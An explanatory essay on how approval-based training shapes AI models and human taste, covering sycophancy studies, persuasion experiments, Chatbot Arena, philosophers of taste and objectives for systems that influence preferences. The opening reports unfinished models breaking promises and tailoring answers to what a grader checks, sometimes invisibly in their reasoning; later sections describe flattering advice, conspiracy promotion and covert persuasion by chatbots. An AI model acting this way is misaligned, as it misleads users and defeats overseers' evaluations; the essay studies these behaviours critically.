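The late version broke the promise about 87% of the time before it learned from any of the documents. So its honesty depended heavily on whether it believed the grader would reward honesty.

The result suggests that replacing human raters with software can change what a model optimises for without making it optimise for users' interests. It doesn't show that o3 flattered people, since these were unfinished versions of the model doing coding tasks, and Højmark and colleagues say the same model might behave differently in ordinary conversation.

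The concern extends beyond o3. Højmark and colleagues cite reports by Anthropic, another AI company, that early versions of Claude Opus 4.8 sometimes speculated about what a grader would check and tailored their answers to it. A monitor of internal activity also found signs that the model was tracking a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even when neither the instructions nor its written reasoning mentioned one. Someone who read only the finished answer couldn't tell that it had been written with a grader in mind.

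### Advice that takes the user's side

A Reddit user who had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park with no bins asked whether that was all right. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that the most popular human reply said visitors to such parks should take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the user's intention to clean up "commendable" and said it was unfortunate that the park had no bins.

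*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 models with human advisers. On general questions about personal matters, the humans endorsed what the asker had done or planned to do 39% of the time, and the models did so about 48 percentage points more often. The study also tested the models on 2,000 forum posts in which people described a conflict and asked whether they were in the wrong. The forum had decided that all of these posters were in the wrong, but the models sided with them 51% of the time.

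The researchers ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans to find out how such replies affect people. In two, participants imagined being in a conflict where the forum had judged the poster wrong, and read a reply that either supported or criticised what they had done. In the third, participants spent eight turns discussing a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot, which the researchers had set to be either critical or about as sycophantic as commercial models.

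The table shows how much higher or lower people's answers were after sycophantic replies than after critical ones, on a seven-point scale.

| | Imagined conflict, first experiment | Imagined conflict, second experiment | Own conflict |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Felt they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Were willing to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated the reply's quality | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
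| Would return for similar advice | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

People's behaviour also changed a little. When they wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received support. This may be partly because sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view.

Training a chatbot on these quality ratings would therefore make it more sycophantic. The ratings aren't obviously mistaken, since someone who has just quarrelled with her sister may want comfort, which a supportive reply provides. But participants often described the sycophantic chatbot as "objective", "fair" or "honest". They were wrong about this, because a reply that would have supported almost anyone gives a person little information about whether she was right.

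It is harder to say how far the replies distorted people's judgement of the conflicts. In the imagined conflicts, the consensus was at least that the person was wrong, but in the live conversations nobody knew who was right, so some of the people who became surer of themselves may have had good reason to. The experiments also compared supportive replies only with disapproving ones, because people tended to read neutral replies as support. Some of the difference may therefore come from criticism making people more apologetic than they would otherwise have been.

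Participants also answered straight after a single exchange, so the results don't show whether the effects last. The 11 models included GPT-4o and others that companies have since replaced, so the rates of endorsement may be out of date. The finding that people give higher ratings to responses that agree with them is less likely to be out of date, because people change more slowly than models.

Another experiment found the same kind of preference on matters of fact. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a chatbot that argued either for or against it. Both kinds of chatbot changed beliefs substantially, but people rated the one that promoted the theory as more informative and collaborative, and trusted AI more after talking to it.

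This makes approval look like a poor guide to accuracy. Later corrections reversed the effect on people's beliefs, though, and the effect was also avoidable. Telling the chatbot to give only accurate information made it much less effective at promoting conspiracies, and GPT-5.2, a newer model, almost always refused to promote them. Developers can evidently train models to avoid some responses that users would have rated highly.

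### Is it a mistake to prefer the easier text?

Readers' ratings also depend on who they think wrote a text. In one experiment by Cheng and colleagues, participants read identical AI replies labelled as written by a person or by an AI. They rated the quality 0.64 points higher when they thought a person had written the reply, but the replies influenced them just as much under either label. Telling readers that a text comes from an AI may lower their opinion of it without making them less likely to follow it.

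Researchers have to hide who wrote a text to learn what people think of the writing itself. In 2024, Porter and Machery showed non-experts poems by ChatGPT and by well-known poets without saying which were which. The readers guessed the source correctly only 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than chance, and tended to rate ChatGPT's poems higher for qualities such as rhythm and beauty. Porter and Machery suggest that ChatGPT's poems were simpler and so easier for non-experts to understand.

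Visitors to Chatbot Arena also vote before they learn which model wrote which answer. Companies use the resulting rankings to evaluate and advertise their models. But Wen and colleagues point out that the voters are untrained and may spend only a minute on a comparison. Their paper also cites studies in which people approved of flawed answers that sounded confident, flattered them or were long. In one, a model trained on the votes of a question-and-answer site learned to write longer answers of lower quality.

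The Arena's operators have responded with rankings that adjust statistically for length and formatting. The adjustment helps to show whether a model is winning votes by writing long answers full of headings, but not whether those votes were mistaken. An answer about a medicine may be longer because it warns about a dangerous interaction, and a list may be the clearest way to explain how to change a tyre.

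Clarity is a merit in text meant to inform. If two explanations of why rents have risen are equally accurate, a reader is right to prefer the easier one. But she makes a mistake if she takes ease as a sign of truth, or doesn't notice that an explanation is easier because it leaves out half the causes. An expert can check for such omissions by comparing what the two explanations contain.

Poems are different because there may be nothing to check them against. A reader who enjoys a simple poem more than a difficult one isn't wrong about her own enjoyment, but if she also says it is the better poem, she may be judging the difficult one before she has understood it. It would help to ask her again after a second reading or an explanation of the lines that puzzled her. If she then changed her mind, her first rating was probably hasty. If she didn't, critics would need some reason other than haste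 or her lack of expertise to call her mistaken.

Blind comparisons can remove prejudice against AI, but they don't stop readers from judging hastily. If a company trained a model on readers' first impressions of poems, it would get poems that work well on a first reading. Many people may want that from a birthday card, but relying on first impressions would be a bad way to find the next Emily Dickinson, for much the same reason that two short plays were a bad test of an unfamiliar song in Knight's model.

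### Eight weeks of quiet persuasion

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) provides the best evidence that months of using a chatbot don't shift people a great deal, even if a single conversation can shift them by a point or more on a seven-point scale. The study randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

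| | Change in attitude (standard deviations) | Equivalent change on a yes-or-no question |
|---|---:|---:|
| Eight weeks of covert persuasion | 0.034 | 1 percentage point |
| One open conversation | 0.36 | 21 percentage points |

The open conversation had roughly ten times the effect of the covert campaign. This fits other evidence that chatbots are very persuasive when people discuss an issue with them. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters, apparently because they could produce more information faster. After coaching, the human experts could match an AI limited to human speed and message length.

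Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the political danger of chatbots, since a chatbot can't force its users to sit through an argument. Their result is reassuring for anyone who worries that a chatbot could gradually persuade its users by slipping slanted remarks into recipes or spreadsheets. Most people don't discuss economic policy with a chatbot very often, so there are few chances to influence them covertly.

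The experiment is less reassuring about sycophancy. The covert chatbot had to wait for its subject to come up and then argue against what the user already thought. With a sycophantic chatbot, users raise the subject themselves, such as a quarrel, a business plan or an unfinished novel, and the chatbot tells them something they are already inclined to believe. In that respect, the conversations Cheng and colleagues studied are closer to the open conversation than to the covert campaign.

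A chatbot's approval may also distort people's political views less than their judgements of their own work. Someone with an opinion about economic policy has probably heard arguments on both sides, and will hear more from the news and her friends. A novelist who shows each new chapter to a chatbot may have no other reader. If it praises every chapter, she could become confident in a weak book without changing her standards, and might still see the same faults in another writer's work. Or she might start to think that good novels sound like hers. An editor's rejection would give her reason to doubt her book, but would do much less to correct her idea of what a good novel sounds like.

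## When is a changed taste a worse one?

Two hypothetical seventeen-year-olds, Ruth and Lena, like the same pop songs. Ruth's music teacher spends two years leading her through Bartók's string quartets, which she hates at first and comes to love. Over the same two years, Lena's feed plays her the catchiest fifteen seconds of thousands of songs, and she comes to love these hooks and find whole songs tedious. Both are content, and neither wants her old taste back.

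Most people would say that Ruth has gained something and Lena has lost something. The teacher changed Ruth at least as much as the feed changed Lena, so a critic of feeds needs a standard beyond the fact of change to defend this judgement. That standard could concern the taste a person ends up with, how she came by it, or whether she approves of it.

The two cases differ in several ways at once, and changing some details helps separate those differences. A teacher could make Ruth love Bartók and despise everything else, while a feed could detect that Lena lingers on string music and lead her to the same quartets. Anyone who prefers the feed's influence here isn't objecting to feeds as such.

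### Judges who know both

The Scottish philosopher David Hume, in *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757), partly accepts the saying that there is no disputing about tastes. A feeling refers to nothing beyond itself, so Lena can't be mistaken about enjoying a hook. But Hume thinks some people perceive more than others. He retells a story from *Don Quixote* in which two men taste wine from a cask. One detects a hint of leather and the other iron. Everyone laughs at them until the cask is empty and an old key on a leather thong turns up at the bottom.

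Hume's standard of taste is the joint verdict of "true judges", who have good sense, delicate perception, practice, wide experience of other works and no prejudice. Lena lacks practice with anything long and has little to compare her hooks with. Hume also warns that a first encounter brings a "flutter or hurry of thought", and that some showy works please at first but soon lose their appeal. If Lena's favourite hooks from March bore her by May, while Ruth still finds new things in the same quartet after two years, Hume would count that in Ruth's favour. Lena could reply that she has a constant supply of new hooks, so none of them needs to last.

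Hume also thinks some differences in taste are blameless. A reader may love Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty without being wrong at any age. But Hume thinks a critic who approves of only one kind of writing makes a mistake. On this view, Lena's love of hooks may be innocent, but it is a problem that she can no longer enjoy anything else. Ruth would have the same problem if her teacher had taught her to despise pop.

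In *Utilitarianism* (1861), John Stuart Mill proposes a similar test for pleasures. One pleasure is better in kind than another if all or almost all people who know both decidedly prefer it and wouldn't give it up for any amount of the other. If these judges disagree, the majority decides. Ruth qualifies as a judge because she loved pop first, but Lena doesn't because she knows only one of the two pleasures.

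Mill expects the objection that many cultivated people sink into lesser pleasures as they age. He answers that they had already lost the capacity for higher ones, because that capacity is "a very tender plant" that dies without use. If two years of hooks have left Lena unable to follow a ten-minute piece, she hasn't really chosen hooks over longer music.

It is much less clear that people who know both kinds of thing prefer the one critics favour. Meskin and colleagues found that people liked Thomas Kinkade's paintings less as they saw more of them, but that finding covers only one painter. Many people who know both highbrow and popular music enjoy both. In 1996 the sociologists Richard Peterson and Roger Kern reported that Americans with highbrow tastes had become more likely to enjoy popular genres as well. Few such listeners would give up either Bartók or pop entirely for the other, so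 neither passes Mill's strict test.

Mill allows that people often choose a nearer pleasure they know to be less valuable, so he could say that a connoisseur who plays Abba after work is giving in to temptation. But if every choice of Bartók counts as judgement and every choice of Abba as weakness, no evidence could count against his view.

Competent judges also select themselves. Suppose 100 students begin a course on difficult music, 30 finish it, and 27 of those prefer quartets to pop. That is 90% of the finishers, but if only 14 of the 70 who dropped out would have preferred quartets had they finished, the figure for the whole class would be 41%. A fairer test would be to give everyone a thorough course in both kinds of music, in random order, keep dropouts to a minimum, and find out what people still listened to five years later.

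### The charge of elitism

People with money and free time find it easier to become competent judges, and may mistake their own habits for a standard. Hume thought that calling John Bunyan the equal of the essayist Joseph Addison was like claiming that a molehill is as high as Tenerife. Bunyan was a tinker with little schooling, and his *Pilgrim's Progress* is now better known than anything Addison wrote.

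In *Distinction* (1979), the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu used surveys of French people to argue that taste marks class. Bach's *Well-Tempered Clavier*, for instance, appealed mostly to highly educated people, and *The Blue Danube* to workers. People who absorb the approved tastes at home seem to have them naturally, so a social advantage can pass for personal merit. In *Why We Like Things* (2026), the writer Celine Nguyen describes something similar at a technology startup. The chief executive encouraged staff to watch French New Wave films, and senior designers in Issey Miyake clothes won trust partly through their taste.

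If Bourdieu is right, agreement among critics is weaker evidence than it looks, because critics from similar schools don't judge independently. The quartets may still have something in them worth hearing, just as people can say true things in an accent that marks their class. Ruth can partly check her own motives by asking whether she would keep listening if nobody ever found out.

The charge of elitism can also count against feeds. If mostly privileged people enjoy difficult music, one remedy is to teach it to everyone else. Nguyen recounts how the politician William Ewart urged Parliament in 1835 to spread knowledge of the fine arts "among the people", which led to public design schools and museums such as the V&A. Ewart mainly wanted British factories to compete with French ones, but he treated taste as something anyone could learn. A feed that predicts Lena's taste from people like her,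 and plays her only what they already enjoy, may leave the class divide unchanged.

### How she came by it

Whether a changed taste is worse may depend on how it formed. The philosopher Jon Elster took the title of *Sour Grapes* (1983) from the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster calls a preference adaptive when it adjusts to what is available without the person intending it. The fox's contentment is a poor reason to think he is no worse off without grapes. Elster distinguishes adaptation from deliberately reshaping one's desires and from learning through experience of the alternatives. One sign of adaptation is that the old preference returns when the missing options become available again.

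Lena's wish for whole songs may have faded because her feed stopped offering them. If a few months of listening to albums revived that wish, her love of hooks alone was probably adaptive. If she still preferred hooks after getting to know both again, the change would look more like learning. The fable doesn't fit her perfectly, because the fox couldn't reach the grapes, whereas Lena could have searched for an album at any time.

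Elster's test also catches tastes that few people would regret. If Ruth had grown up in a house with only classical records, her love of Bartók would have adapted to what was available too. Adapting can also be sensible. A woman who loses her high-frequency hearing and gradually comes to prefer the cello to the violin is better off than if she spent her life missing violins. The fact that a taste adapted is a reason to check whether the person has lost something, but it doesn't prove that she has.

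Agnes Callard's *Aspiration* (2018) describes a more active way to acquire a taste. One example is a student in a music appreciation class who can't yet hear what is good about the music. She hopes to gain a full grasp of its value, so she can't already be acting on one. If she wanted only a good grade, she wouldn't be trying to grasp that value. Callard says the student acts on a "proleptic" reason, which stands in for a reason she will understand properly only if she succeeds.

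This distinguishes Ruth from Lena if Ruth asked for lessons because she suspected she was missing something. Her teacher was then helping her do something she had chosen to do, whereas Lena never set out to find whole songs tedious. But people acquire many good tastes without seeking them. A child may pick up her grandmother's love of folk songs, and a bored class may come to love a quartet they heard only because it was on the syllabus. People can also aspire to almost anything. A would-be songwriter might work for months to appreciate what makes a fifteen-second hook succeed, and end up loving the same hooks as Lena.

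Aspiration is therefore a better guide to who was pursuing a change in taste than to whether the change was an improvement. Recommendation systems could still use it. If a listener tells Spotify that she wants to learn to like jazz, a system that took this seriously would keep playing some jazz even in the weeks when she skipped it.

### Whose approval counts?

A critic could leave aside the merits of tastes and how they form, and ask the listener whether she approves of the change in her own taste, but it is hard to decide when to ask her.

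The philosopher L. A. Paul calls an experience transformative if it changes what a person cares about and teaches her what something is like, which she couldn't have known beforehand. Paul's main example is becoming a parent. Learning to love Bartók is usually a smaller change, but it raises the same problem. At seventeen, Ruth would have refused two years of string quartets without knowing what she was refusing. If people's earlier selves could veto such changes, much education would be impossible.

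Some of Paul's critics reply that people can extrapolate from similar experiences, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*. Ruth might remember that she once hated coffee and conclude that she could grow to like Bartók. That would improve her guess, but it would also give her a reason not to treat her present dislike as final.

Gradual changes are even harder to approve in advance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of love. No single coffee or dinner transforms anyone, but after some decades a person may have a life she couldn't have imagined. Lena's taste changed one swipe at a time, so she never faced a decision about it.

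Asking the later self creates the opposite problem. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein popularised a similar test for nudges, which steer people's choices without removing any options. A nudge should leave people better off "as judged by themselves". But Sunstein (2017), in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, acknowledges that the test gives no unique answer when the nudge shapes the preferences people later judge by. A feed that could make people love whatever it played would always pass. Ruth and Lena are both glad of what happened to them, and would probably have been just as glad if they had swapped places.

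Pettigrew (2022), in *Nudging for changing selves*, shows that requiring approval from both selves can also fail, although it seems safer. He compares two people deciding whether to adopt a child, using numbers to represent how much each values the two possible lives.

| | Childless life | Life as a parent |
|---|---:|---:|
| Happy parent, before | 12 | 8 |
| Happy parent, after adopting | 4 | 128 |
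| Unhappy parent, before | 120 | 128 |
| Unhappy parent, after adopting | 8 | 12 |

The unhappy parent prefers parenthood both before and after he adopts. But he values his life as a parent at only 12, whereas he would have gone on valuing his life at 120 if he hadn't adopted. Something similar could happen to a listener who longs to be a connoisseur, trains her ear until almost every performance disappoints her, and still wouldn't want her untrained ear back.

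Pettigrew's solution is for a person to choose on behalf of all her selves, by taking a weighted average of how much each values a given life. Suppose the present self gets three-quarters of the weight and the future self a quarter. Becoming a parent is then worth

$$
\tfrac34(8)+\tfrac14(128)=38 \quad\text{to the happy parent,}\qquad
\tfrac34(128)+\tfrac14(12)=99 \quad\text{to the unhappy one.}
$$

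Remaining childless is worth 12 and 120 respectively, so the happy parent should adopt and the unhappy one shouldn't. On this view, a nudge is legitimate if the weighted averages favour it both before and after.

This gives a plausible verdict on Ruth if quartets matter to her as much as the child matters to the happy parent. But Lena's numbers could be the same. In the happy parent's case, giving the future self any weight above one-thirtieth favours the change. If a system made people love its products intensely enough, their later preferences could therefore outweigh almost any reluctance they felt at the start. Pettigrew lets people ignore a self whose values they find morally abhorrent, but that exception doesn't cover a liking for hooks, which isn't immoral.

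Paul objects that the method treats a person's future selves as though they were other people, and that it assumes different selves' values can be measured on one scale. Lena's 128 for hooks might not be in the same units as her earlier 12 for pop. Pettigrew notes that people often haven't decided how much weight to give their future selves, so a platform that used his test would sometimes have to guess at a weighting that didn't yet exist.

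### Eight objectives for a system that changes its users

Engineers face this problem whenever they build a system that serves preferences it can also influence. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) states it formally. Standard methods give a system one fixed reward function, a rule that scores what it does. The paper instead lets the reward depend on θ, the person's state of mind, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions. At each step *t* the system takes an action $a_t$ in a situation $s_t$. The action may change both θ and the situation, which becomes $s_{t+1}$. A person in state θ values that step at $R_\theta(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$, so the designer has to decide which θ to use when scoring the system.

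In the main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob initially values exposure at −100 and being left alone at 10. A single exposure makes him a believer, who values further exposure at 100 and being left alone at −100. The table adds up the values over three steps, as judged by different versions of Bob.

| Whose valuation counts | Expose him every time | Leave him alone |
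|---|---:|---:|
| Bob at each moment | 100 | 30 |
| Bob as he was at the start | −300 | 30 |
| Bob as he is at the end | 300 | 30 |

A system that maximises satisfaction at each moment will convert Bob, because two happy steps outweigh one unhappy one. Carroll and colleagues think recommenders trained by reinforcement learning come closest to this objective. Maximising Bob's approval at the end favours converting him even more strongly. They compare this second objective to training chatbots on ratings people give after reading an answer, which can reward flattery.

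Counting only the original Bob's valuation protects him here, but the same rule would have kept Ruth from Bartók. It also does not always prevent harmful influence. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he would hate the life. A system that followed only his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, however miserable he became.

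They also examine five other objectives:

- **Look only one step ahead.** The system wouldn't convert Bob, but would keep feeding conspiracy theories to someone who already believed them. It would also use clickbait, which pays off at once and costs trust later.
- **Use the preferences the person would have developed without the system.** This leaves no room for a teacher who takes Ruth somewhere she wouldn't have gone alone, and could still push the poet into poetry.
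- **Satisfy people at each moment, but only in ways that leave their preferences developing as they would have without the system.** This rules out the teacher too, and in most of the examples the system does nothing.
- **Treat one state of mind as authoritative.** This could work well if the designer chose the right one, but the choice requires the very standard that critics of feeds are looking for.
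- **Act only when every version of the person would find the result at least as good as inaction.** Among the actions that pass, the system picks one that can't be improved for one version without making it worse for another. The young Ruth objects to Bartók, so it would leave her alone.

The eight objectives fail for related reasons. If the changed person's approval counts, the system can score better by changing people so that they approve. If it doesn't count, the system cannot identify a change for the better that the person would at first have refused. Giving every version of the person a veto avoids harming any of them, but the versions often disagree so much that nothing is allowed.

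A more sophisticated formula might not help. Carroll and colleagues describe a second case, in which an AI trainer can nudge Diana to exercise. She hates the nudges when she is tired but wants them once she is energised. The researchers give this case the same numbers as Bob's, although many people would welcome the nudges and object to the conspiracy theories. Ruth and Lena could also have identical numbers, and then nobody could use a formula based only on those numbers to approve of the teacher and condemn the feed.

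Knowing which preferences people want to develop might separate them, but the model has no direct way to record this information, such as Ruth's request for lessons. Carroll and colleagues suggest adding such preferences, though the designer would still have to decide how much they count. Their tiny examples, with invented values, prove that each objective can fail, but not that it usually would. They also point out that people help one another acceptably without a general theory. A good teacher can ask Ruth how the lessons are going and stop if she is miserable, while a feed that learned only from clicks would miss most of what the teacher noticed.

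### If everyone came to like the same things

If feeds led a whole country to love hooks and everyone was as content as Lena, no individual would have a complaint, but something might still be lost.

Some people's tastes wouldn't change, and they would be the first to suffer. Imagine a city of 200,000 people with a string quartet that needs 1,000 regular listeners to survive. If 1% of residents love quartets, it has 2,000 listeners. If that falls to 0.4%, it has 800 and disbands, and those 800 people lose their quartet because their neighbours' tastes changed. Someone who wanted to learn to play this music might never find a teacher. New styles also often begin with small audiences, as hip-hop did in the Bronx, so a country where everyone had the same taste would probably produce fewer of them.

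A public that could no longer follow long pieces would also be worse at noticing its own mistakes. Hume and Mill both rely on the judgement of people who know more than one kind of thing. Without such people, nobody could say from experience whether hooks were a poor substitute for long pieces, and even if everyone were content, that would not be evidence that the substitute was adequate.

A country that loved only Bartók would have no dance music and would suffer the same losses, so they don't depend on hooks being bad. They are practical losses, which archives, subsidies and good teaching could reduce. If every kind of music remained available and people could easily learn to enjoy it, it is harder to say who would be worse off. Some people value a variety of tastes for its own sake, as they might value a variety of languages. Others think a loss has to be a loss to someone, so they would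 see little to regret.

Shared tastes have benefits too. People enjoy singing the same songs at a wedding or arguing about the same series at work, and public broadcasters have long tried to give audiences a common culture as well as a varied one. A feed could undermine that common culture while increasing variety across the country, if it gave each person a different narrow obsession and little to discuss with anyone else. A platform that wanted to protect diversity would therefore need to look at the range of things each person can enjoy, as well as the number of different things people play in total.
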